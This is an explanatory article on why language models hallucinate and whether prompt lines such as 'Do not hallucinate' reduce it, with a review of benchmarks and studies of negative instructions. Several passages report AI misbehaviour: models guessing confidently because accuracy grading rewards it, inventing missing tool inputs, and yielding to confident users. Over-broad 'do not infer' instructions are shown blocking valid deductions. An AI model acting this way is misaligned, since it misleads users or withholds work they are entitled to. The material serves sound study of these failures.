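# Negative instructions and the limits of self-knowledge in reducing LLM hallucination

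## What hallucination is and why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the sources it was given. Hallucination rates have fallen a good deal since the early chatbots, but the problem persists. Users, and companies that build products on LLMs, often respond by adding a line to the prompt (the text that goes into the model) telling the model not to make things up. Whether this can work depends partly on why models make things up.

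In a small test reported in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and requested a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

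### One token at a time

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

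p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, the long first stage of training, by predicting the next token in a huge body of text. Nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false.

Suppose the text so far is "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". The model has learned from many biographies in its training text that a date comes next and what a date looks like, which is enough to produce a well-formed sentence. If Kalai's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model spreads probability over many dates, and the software still picks one. The result has the same grammar and confident tone as a sentence about Einstein's birthday, which the training text repeats many times. Always picking the most probable token would not help, because the model would then give the same unsupported date every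 time.

Kalai and colleagues think it is a mistake to blame hallucination on word-by-word generation, because human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their own explanation applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text, however it generates the words.

### Contradicting a source and contradicting the world

If a user pastes in a contract and the model's summary includes a clause that the contract lacks, researchers call the error an intrinsic hallucination because it departs from the source. Anyone with the contract can catch it. The invented birthday is an extrinsic hallucination. The prompt contains nothing to check it against, so a reader has to consult another source.

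The word "extrinsic" has no settled meaning. Kalai and colleagues use it for statements that contradict either the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard test set) for hallucination, restricts it to statements inconsistent with the training data. Under that definition, a model that repeats an error from its training text has made a factual mistake but has not hallucinated. An earlier theoretical framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth separate from the training data. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact in that framework is whatever belongs to the distribution of training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks.

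These narrower definitions help researchers trace where an error came from. They are less useful to someone who has to rely on an answer, because that person can look up a date but usually can't search the training data. The broad definition is more practical for that reader because it counts false statements whatever their origin.

A confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap in what the model knows, as the three birthdays did. A model that repeats a popular myth from its training text is also hallucinating, but it isn't confabulating, because it isn't filling a gap.

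### Why error-free training text still leads to errors

Even a model trained only on true statements will generally write some false ones. The main theorem of Kalai and colleagues shows why by comparing writing valid text with recognising it.

Take all the plausible texts that a model might produce and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Now imagine a test, which the authors call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random, and a classifier has to label each item as valid or as an error. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The theorem then ties the share of errors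 in the model's own writing, err, to its misclassification rate on the test, err_IIV:

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures a weak form of calibration, which is the agreement between confidence and results. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance. The term δ is the gap between the probability that the model places on all texts above the threshold and the probability that the training distribution places on them. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down.

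In the proof, a misclassified text is either an error that the model rates above the threshold or a valid text that it rates below. Each error above the threshold has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that weight. The valid texts below the threshold make up some share of the training distribution, and the test counts them at half weight, which gives the factor of 2 again. A calibrated model gives about the same share of its own output to texts below the threshold. At most |V| valid texts lie there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of that output must be errors.

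A model will write falsehoods wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. Spelling is easy because it follows patterns that recur everywhere. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language account, illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. With enough labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures would teach it to identify an animal's birthday, because nothing in a picture indicates the date.

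For facts of this kind, the theory gives a lower bound on the hallucination rate. It uses an estimator from Alan Turing, who gauged how much remains unseen by the share of observations that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. The exact bound is somewhat lower, because with N training examples the theorem subtracts δ, which is 2/364 for birthdays, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. That last term is nearly 12 percentage points at a million examples, which leaves a bound of roughly 8%, and about 1.5 points at a hundred million, which leaves 18%.

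The estimate, which is based on the count of facts that appear only once in training data, does not explain every familiar hallucination. It correctly predicts that models rarely err on national capitals, which appear many times. But books and articles also tend to appear several times, in publication lists and other people's references, and models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues reasonably attribute this to a poor fit between the model and the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

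The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable either. A program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Its δ would be large, because "I don't know" would be far more common in its answers than in its training text. The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining, and developers train them further before release.

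*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature* in April, states the bound in the same form as the preprint. It also cites an empirical study by Miao and Kearns as largely confirming the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination; the preprint had mentioned that study without assessing it. As the new title suggests, the published version shifts the emphasis to the other half of the argument, which concerns grading.

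### Why grading by accuracy rewards a guess

Later training reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. According to the paper, this is because developers choose data, methods and models by their scores on benchmarks. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so abstention (declining to answer) scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, so guessing has the higher expected score however unsure the model is.

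Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention may get only 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing factual errors gets 5 or 6.

This half of the argument is less secure than the theorem. Scoring by accuracy arithmetically rewards guessing, but the claim that this reward keeps models guessing is about how companies develop them. Neither version of the paper tests that claim by training a model under two grading schemes and comparing the results. OpenAI grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

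The proposed remedy is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying through by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, and so p > t. With this penalty, a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

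At t = 0 there is no penalty, and scoring is by ordinary accuracy. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75, and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but 0.75/0.25 is 3, as in the *Nature* version.) With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70% the expected score is −0.2, so the model should abstain.

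Both versions propose stating the penalty in the question. The *Nature* version calls this an "open rubric" and adds an experiment on how models respond. The rule also assumes that something in the model tracks p; whether anything does is a separate question.

### Counting what abstention costs

A hypothetical model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 100%, and its false-answer rate, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 40%. If it instead abstains on 30 of the questions, 25 of which it would have got wrong, it gives 55 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Coverage drops to 70% and the false-answer rate to 15/70, or about 21%, but the model loses 5 correct answers.

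Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for wrong answers. On accuracy alone, the model's score falls from 60 points to 55. With 1 point off for each wrong answer, it rises from 20 to 40, and with 3 points off, it rises from −60 to 10. The two policies score the same at a penalty of 0.2, which corresponds to a threshold of one in six, the share of the withheld answers that were right.

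The same example shows that calibrated confidence doesn't always help a model choose which questions to skip. Suppose the model had attached a confidence of 17% to each of the 30 answers it withheld and 79% to each of the other 70. It would be calibrated, since 5 of the 30 and 55 of the 70 were right, and any threshold between the two figures would make it skip the 30 questions it was most likely to get wrong. A model that attached 60% to all 100 answers would also be calibrated, but its confidence couldn't be used to choose among them. Kalai and colleagues give the more extreme case of a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but hallucinates every time.

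Real models differ widely in this trade-off. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, mostly from 2024, on questions drawn from Wikipedia. GPT-4o declined only 4% of the questions, and 45% of its answers were wrong. Llama-3.1-405B declined 57%, and 27% of its answers were wrong, but it answered only 32% of all the questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Bang and colleagues count refusals as failures too, because both models were very probably trained on Wikipedia.

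Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, though it made more than three times as many errors. GPT-5-mini was also unreliable, since it answered only about 37% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point, and an abstention scores 0, both models score below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

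The *Nature* version also tests a simple safeguard on four larger models, queried in February 2026. Each model answers every SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The figures below are percentages of all questions under the ordinary prompt, which mentions no penalty. The wrong-answer figures are the published accuracy minus the published score with a penalty of 1, so rounding may put them off by a point.

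| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The safeguard reduced every model's wrong answers by more than its correct ones, but the ratio varied. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points and its error rate by 30, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 10 and 19. The tests used default settings and did not equalise cost, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best. It does support the paper's criticism of accuracy as a measure, since a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the safeguard for all four models.

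## "Do not hallucinate" in Apple's and other companies' prompts

Adding a sentence to the prompt takes much less computation than asking every question twice, and Apple appears to have tried it. In August 2024, a Reddit user found prompt files in the macOS 15.1 developer beta, a test version for programmers. One prompt ended with "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* (2024) called the find a rare glimpse of how Apple directs its AI features, such as Smart Reply in Mail and Memories in Photos.

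The two sentences came from a system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's message to set the model's behaviour. The blogger Simon Willison reproduced the prompt in full in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (2024). The model would receive an email, a draft reply, and a set of questions with their answers. It had to use the answers to revise the draft into a concise, natural reply of at most 50 words. heise's *AI*, a news report on the discovery, describes a companion prompt that had the model write such questions, each with a two-word answer, so that the user could reply by tapping buttons.

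Apple's negative instruction guarded against a fairly narrow kind of error, in which the model adds details that the prompt doesn't support. Suppose a colleague suggests lunch on Thursday, the user taps "Yes, Thursday", and the finished reply adds "See you at 12.30". If nobody mentioned a time, the model hallucinated it, and the user can catch the error by rereading the email. The model can avoid this error by keeping to the text in the prompt, without having to judge whether it knows a fact about the world, as it would with a stranger's birthday.

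Whether the instruction helped is unknown, because the files contain prompts but no test results. Willison first took them as a sign that Apple relied on prompts instead of fine-tuned models, then added a correction. Apple may have used both, because a developer can tune a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter to work with one specific prompt. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, called the adapter, and leaves the main model unchanged. If Apple trained an adapter on good replies that all followed this prompt, the model learned its behavior from the replies, and the instruction may only be part of the text that came before every training reply. Deleting it could then make the replies worse even if the model had never learned what "hallucinate" means.

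Commentators in heise's report doubted that an instruction could stop a model from inventing facts. They had the same doubt about another of Apple's instructions, to output only valid JSON (a strict data format), but noted that software can test whether the output is valid and ask again if it isn't. That test doesn't rely on the model's own report. No such simple test exists for "Do not make up factual information".

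### Goldberg's two conditions

In *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?*, posted a month later, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (yoavg, 2024) defended the instruction. His gut reaction had been that it was silly, but on reflection he thought it could work under two conditions. The model must have an internal signal that bears on whether it is hallucinating and that can be influenced. It must also connect the words "don't hallucinate" with that signal or with a behaviour that reduces errors.

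Goldberg bases the signal on a presumption that retrieving a fact from memory and improvising an answer are different behaviours with different internal mechanisms. He cites work that used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to infer whether the model was "lying" or whether a question was unanswerable. His argument also requires that the signal can be influenced, and later work supports this. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) altered the internal state of the model Qwen2.5-7B as it generated text. Pushing the state away from a "hallucination direction" gave a better score than any of ten random pushes, and pushing towards it gave a worse score than any of them. Because the experiment changed the model's internal state directly, it doesn't show that a sentence in the prompt would have the same effect.

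Goldberg considers the link easy to train once the signal exists. In preference fine-tuning, a developer shows the model pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusts it to favour the better one. If some prompts contain "don't hallucinate" and the better answer is the one with nothing made up, the model can learn to associate the phrase with whatever distinguishes the two answers. He thinks strong recent models probably had such training because the term is so popular, but this is a guess about unpublished data.

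Training a model to be more careful in general would not teach it to respond to the instruction "do not hallucinate." In *HypoTermInstruct*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel built a dataset of 31,487 responses to 11,151 questions. It uses questions about nonexistent terms to teach models to acknowledge uncertainty. A model that learned this perfectly would admit uncertainty with or without the instruction, so the instruction itself would make no difference.

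Goldberg also mentions a behaviour that doesn't require the model to detect its own errors. It could sharpen its output distribution, which means moving probability towards the options that are already most likely. Suppose the model gives 70% to the right year of a treaty and 10% to each of three wrong years. The software will then choose a wrong year 30% of the time. Squaring each probability and rescaling so that they again add up to 1 gives the right year

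0.7² / (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 0.49 / 0.52 ≈ 94%

and the error rate drops to about 6%. As Goldberg notes, this helps only if the answer is in the model's parameters. If the model has never seen a birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, squaring and rescaling leaves every date at 1/365.

One commenter on the post objected that a language model only manipulates symbols, and that rearranging them can't reveal which of many possible worlds is the real one. This objection challenges the signal, but Goldberg's condition requires only that inventing look different from remembering inside the model, much as a person who has never been to Peru can tell whether she is recalling its capital or guessing. The objection is much stronger for falsehoods that the model has learned. If the training text repeats a myth often enough, the model retrieves it in the same way as a fact, and a signal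 that separates retrieval from improvisation won't catch it. So even if both of Goldberg's conditions hold, the instruction may reduce confabulation without reducing learned errors.

Another commenter warned that using the word "hallucinate" might make a model hallucinate more, which implies that the phrase could be tied to the wrong behaviour. Models do sometimes use a word that a prompt has forbidden, but that is easier to explain because the prompt contains the word. "Do not hallucinate" doesn't contain a false date, for example, that the model could repeat. The warning would be right only if the phrase made models more likely to invent things in general, which is possible but could be settled only by measurement.

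Goldberg was puzzled that developers don't train a model to hallucinate less all the time if it can do so on request. He suspected that there were unwanted side effects and invited people who knew of any to tell him. One possible side effect is fewer correct answers. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on four models lowered the share of correct answers in all four, and a developer might not want that for every user.

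### The missing experiment

Some users say the instruction works. A developer who replied to Goldberg reported "much success" with it, especially on larger models. But the developer also adds outside information to the prompt, feeds the output back to the model for correction, and lets the model reject bad input, so it is hard to know how much the instruction contributed.

No published experiment appears to have tested the line "do not hallucinate" alone by running the same questions with and without it. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) comes closest. It tested the model Qwen2.5 on the 450 questions in the HalluQA benchmark, using two prompts. The control prompt only asked for an answer. The other asked the model to describe its thought process, state its confidence, cite relevant information and make sure the answer agreed with the facts. Hallucinated answers fell from 124 (27.6%) with the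 control prompt to 101 (22.4%) with the other.

That is weak support for Apple's line. Only the last of the four requests resembles it, and the drop may have come from the reasoning or the citations instead. The drop may also be due to chance, since treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 10.8 percentage points. Both runs used the same questions, so comparing them question by question could show more firmly whether the drop is real.

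A proper test would count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. It would compare prompts with and without the instruction, plus a third with an irrelevant sentence in its place, to check whether adding any sentence changes the results.

### How "do not guess" can block a valid deduction

Software companies have more experience with instructions like "do not hallucinate" than published experiments reflect, and they share some of it in their advice to customers. Google's prompting guide for its Gemini 3 models warns against open-ended instructions such as "do not infer" and "do not guess", because the model may apply them too broadly and fail at basic logic, arithmetic, or combining information from different parts of a document.

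The guide's example of a bad prompt is "What was the profit? Do not infer." Suppose the document gives revenue of $10 million and costs of $7 million but never states the profit. Subtracting costs from revenue is a safe inference, but a model that takes the instruction literally will not make it, and so will leave the question unanswered.

Google's replacement tells the model to "perform calculations and logical deductions based strictly on the provided text" and adds "Do not introduce external information." The second part is still a negative instruction, but it identifies what is off limits. A reader can check whether the model obeyed by looking for claims that neither appear in the text nor follow from it. "Do not guess" is harder to check because a correct guess and a remembered fact can look identical.

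The guide doesn't follow this advice consistently. Its sample prompt for keeping a model to a supplied text includes "Do not assume or infer from the provided facts", which is close to the wording it warns against. The two are consistent if the sample is meant only for reporting what a document states and the advice is meant for questions that require some reasoning. A developer who copied the sample into a tool for financial questions would run into the problem Google describes.

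Gemini may drop a negative constraint that comes too early in a complex request, so Google recommends putting the source material first, then the main task, and the constraints last. Apple's two sentences came at the end of its system prompt, although Apple was using a different model.

For obscure topics and for actions the model may be unable to perform, Google suggests splitting the prompt into two steps. In its example, the model first verifies "with high confidence" that it can open the home page of the New York Times. If it can't, it writes "No Info" and stops. A program could check that step, because there is a record of whether the software opened the page. For a question about an obscure village, however, the first step again depends on the model's ability to judge what it knows. The guide gives no error rates for any of these wordings, so its warnings are best read as Google's reports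 of what can go wrong.

### Claude's system prompts from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of its Claude apps. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reported on the start of the practice, with notes going back to 12 July 2024. In Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the prompt from that date for Claude Opus 3 told the model to warn users that it "may hallucinate" when it gave very detailed information about a very obscure subject. The prompt defined this as information "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet". Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a similar rule and also had to tell users that it might hallucinate citations and that they should double-check them. The prompt for Claude Haiku 3, the smallest of the three models, contained no such warning.

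The rule for obscure subjects fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues well, since their lower bound on hallucination comes from facts that appear only once in the training text. The rule is also relatively easy to follow, because Claude only had to recognize that a subject was obscure, which is often apparent from the question, rather than detect that a particular answer was wrong. The separate rule for citations covers a case that the count of facts appearing only once explains poorly.

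The table compares six of the published prompts.

| Model | Date of prompt | What the model should tell users about possible errors | Knowledge date in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3 | July 2024 | No instruction | August 2023 |
| Opus 3 | July 2024 | It may hallucinate on very obscure subjects | August 2023 |
| Sonnet 3.5 | July 2024 | It may hallucinate on very obscure subjects and in citations | April 2024 |
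| Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | It may hallucinate on very obscure subjects and very recent events | October 2024 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | It is not certain, when that is the case | January 2026 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | It is not certain, when that is the case | January 2026 |

Sonnet 3.7 also had a stricter rule on citations. When users asked about papers or books on a niche topic, it had to avoid citing particular works unless it had access to search or a database.

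All three prompts of July 2024 already included a knowledge date, but the later wording is more explicit. Opus 4.7's prompt calls it the "reliable knowledge cutoff date", past which Claude can't answer questions reliably, and has the model direct users to web search for anything more recent. The warning with the word "hallucinate" is gone. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page that reproduces the English prompt, has the model say when it isn't certain that something it recalls is true and suggest turning on web search.

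In 2024 the warning depended mainly on the subject of the question. Under the 2026 wording it depends on how certain the model is about what it recalls, so the model will not warn the reader about an error it is confident in. Both versions give the reader a reason to check a false statement if the warning appears in the right places, but neither removes the statement from the answer. The prompts contain no data on how often the warning appears where it is needed.

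The published text may also be incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked the newer Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt didn't mention. The model described rules for the tool and attributed them to further blocks of instructions, including some on web search and citations. Willison concluded that Anthropic leaves important parts unpublished. The model's own account is not ideal evidence, but it suggests that a warning removed from the core prompt may still appear elsewhere.

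### What happens when a prompt asks for brevity

A line in the prompt that doesn't mention accuracy can still affect it. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI-testing company Giskard, compared two kinds of system prompt on 17 models. Neutral prompts told the model, for example, that its task was to answer the user's questions, while concise prompts told it to answer briefly. The researchers used several wordings of each kind so that the result wouldn't depend on one phrase.

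They wrote the questions in English, French and Spanish from both reliable sources, such as Wikipedia and large newspapers, and unreliable ones, such as satirical websites and ironic forum posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. The sample wrong answer named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders, with a code name. Three LLMs (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged each answer by majority vote, using a reference answer or, for satirical material, an explanation of the joke. People reviewed about 100 outputs for each part of the hallucination test to check the judges' reliability.

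Asking for brevity significantly changed the results of 11 of the 17 models, after a correction for testing many models at once, and lowered their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini among those with significant drops. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro remained largely stable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were also judges, which could have inflated their overall scores. This is less likely to explain their stability, because a judge that favoured its own answers would presumably do so under both kinds of prompt.

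Giskard's post on the results, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, claims that system instructions "dramatically impact hallucination rates". That is fair for the worst-affected models but not for the six that showed no significant effect.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to reject a false claim. In the example about France, a model can name a country in one word, but it needs a sentence or two to explain that the story is satire. This explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it separately. If it is right, the finding may not apply to straightforward questions, such as the capital of Peru, which contain no false claim to reject. Apple's mail prompt forbade hallucination and asked for a concise reply of at most 50 words, but its model was rewriting a draft from supplied answers, so Phare is only loosely relevant.

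Users' wording had a comparable effect. Ten of the 17 models were significantly worse at debunking false claims, by up to 15%, when the user sounded confident. In another part of the test, models had to fill in the inputs for a software tool. When the user left one out, the models tended to invent it instead of withholding the request.

The second version of the benchmark, Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (December 2025), found that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. The comparisons included GPT-5 with GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were better at debunking claims that users stated directly, but had no advantage when the false premise was hidden in a leading question. The newer results include no figure for brevity instructions, so it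 isn't clear whether asking these models for a short answer still makes them less accurate.

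## An experiment on telling a model not to use a word

Several researchers have tested a simpler negative instruction than "do not hallucinate" by telling models not to use a particular word. A program can check whether a model obeyed. The most detailed study is *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), which also examines what happened inside the model when it didn't obey. It is a preprint from January, and Rana has since corrected it and rerun the experiment.

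### How likely the word was without the ban

Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts that each call for one word. Some are idioms with the last word missing, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ____". Others ask for a fact, such as the chemical symbol for gold, or for a common-sense or creative completion. Rana then told the model not to use the expected word, "bush" or "Au" in these examples. The model answered every prompt 16 times, for 40,000 answers in total.

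Semantic pressure, written P₀, is the probability that the model gives the word when it hasn't been told not to. Rana computed it by adding the probabilities of the word's spellings, with and without capitals or a leading space. If the model would complete the idiom with "bush" 95% of the time, P₀ is 0.95.

The more likely the word was without the ban, the more often the model used it anyway. Rana summarised the relation with a logistic curve, which converts any number into a probability:

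p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability that the model uses the banned word. At P₀ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.67 and p is about 6%. At P₀ = 0.9, it is −0.47 and p is about 39%. The table compares the curve, taken at the middle of each range, with what the model did.

| P₀ | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word | Curve at the middle of the range |
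|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

The curve fits the general trend but not the exact shape of the data. The observed rate hardly changes between 0.4 and 0.8, then doubles in the last row. Individual prompts also vary widely around the average.

The ban helped. On the 903 prompts in the last row, the model would have used the word at least 80% of the time without the ban, and it used the word 44% of the time when told not to. But a ban is most useful on these prompts, since there is little reason to forbid a word the model would hardly use anyway. Across all the prompts, the forbidden word appeared in about 23% of answers, and the last row accounts for about 70% of those violations.

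### What happens in the last layers

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. At the position where the answer will start, the layers build up a list of numbers called the residual stream, which the model uses to compute the probability of each possible next token. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier in the text, including the ban, and a feed-forward part, which uses only the information already at the current position. Both parts add their results to the residual stream.

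Rana calculated how much each part raised or lowered the forbidden word's logit, the raw score behind its probability. Raising the logit by one multiplies the word's odds by about 2.7 if nothing else changes. For this analysis, Rana divided the prompts into 624 failures, where the model's top answer was still the forbidden word, and 1,876 successes.

In layers 22 to 27, the feed-forward parts raised the forbidden word's logit in both successes and failures. Attention lowered it in the last three layers. At layer 27, on prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the feed-forward part added 9.7 logits in successes and 12.4 in failures, while attention subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures.

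Some gap between the groups is expected because a failure is defined as a prompt on which the word kept a high score. The logits are more useful for locating the gap. At layer 27, the groups differ about seven times as much in the feed-forward contribution as in the attention contribution. Without the ban, the two groups had nearly identical contributions, so the failures weren't simply prompts that favoured the word more strongly.

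To test whether these layers cause the outcome, Rana used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with the same part from another run. On 250 prompts, Rana ran the model with the ban but replaced the residual stream after one layer with its value from the run without the ban. If the word then became more likely, the original state must have been making it less likely.

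A swap after any of layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. In successes, a swap after any layer up to 25 raised the word's probability by at most 0.07, but a swap after layer 26 raised it by 0.24, and after layer 27 by 0.38. The layer 27 result adds little, because the model computes its answer directly from that state, so the swap restores the answer it would have given without the ban. The layer 25 result is more informative, because the two remaining layers could still read the ban from earlier in the prompt, and they restored most of the suppression by themselves.

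In failures, the swap instead made the forbidden word less likely from layer 20 onwards, by up to 0.15, which means the ban had raised the word's probability on average in this sample. But the sample heavily overrepresents low-pressure failures, in which the ban tends to raise the word's probability, because Rana drew 50 prompts from each row of the table.

### Whether naming the word makes it more likely

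People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Telling a language model "do not say Paris" could similarly make it more likely to say "Paris", because the instruction mentions the word. This effect is called priming, and Rana tested for two possible signs of it.

The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the negation in front of it in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. Strong attention to the forbidden word is compatible with either outcome, because a model has to read it to find out which word to avoid.

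The other sign was the word's probability with and without the ban. The ban raised it in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the word, and in the remaining 33% it made little difference. So priming is a real risk but not the usual reason for failure. These percentages imply that the ban raised the word's probability on about 410 of the 2,500 prompts. The model's top answer still avoided the word on most of those. The 410 includes rises of any size, and some may be noise because rounding alone typically shifts a probability by about 0.003 between runs.

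The revision changed the paper's account of priming. The first version sorted failures into types without checking how often the same signs occurred in successes, and the attention sign later failed that check. Other errors affected the patching and the measure of semantic pressure, so Rana reran all the experiments. The current version describes most failures as suppression that never takes effect in the final layers, although its subtitle is still "Why Negative Constraints Backfire".

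Rana recommends not naming the forbidden word where possible, for example by writing "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris". Rana hasn't tested such wordings. Even if they prevented every failure that involved priming, nearly three-quarters of the failures in this experiment would remain.

Other researchers have also found that naming a word can raise its probability. In a single example in *Revealing the Unwritten*, Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2023) asked a three-billion-parameter model which red berries grow on small green bushes. "Raspberries" was not among the model's three most likely answers at first, but it ranked first after they told the model not to use that word.

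Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, ran a larger test with 5,000 prompts and nine open models. They wrote "do not mention X", followed this with up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of X. In most models, X was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of text. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none of this rebound. However, any recent mention of a word can make it more likely, so this pattern doesn't show that the prohibition was responsible.

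*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) makes the missing comparison, though it measures how easily a concept can be recovered from a model's internal state, not how often the model writes it. A concept that the prompt told the model to avoid was much easier to recover than one the prompt never mentioned, but usually harder to recover than one it mentioned without a ban.

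Researchers also disagree about which parts of a model are responsible. Mann and colleagues attribute the rebound mainly to a few attention heads (separate units within the attention part) in the middle layers. Rana found that attention in the last layers worked against the forbidden word and that the feed-forward parts promoted it. The studies used different models and measures, so both could be right about what they tested.

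Rana tested one fairly small model, so the percentages may not apply to others. The one-word format also makes the ban unusually hard to obey. Gold has only one chemical symbol, so a model that avoids it has to give a wrong answer or none, whereas in ordinary writing it can usually use a synonym.

### Earlier failures and newer models

Researchers had noticed problems with negation well before Rana's experiment. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, took nine sets of questions and reversed the instructions, so that "generate the correct answer" became "generate the incorrect answer". Larger versions of GPT-3 and of OPT, Meta's open model, did better than smaller ones on the original prompts but worse on the reversed ones, largely because they answered as if the instructions had not been reversed. Even the best method tested scored 31.3 percentage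 points below three 13-year-olds who did some of the same tasks.

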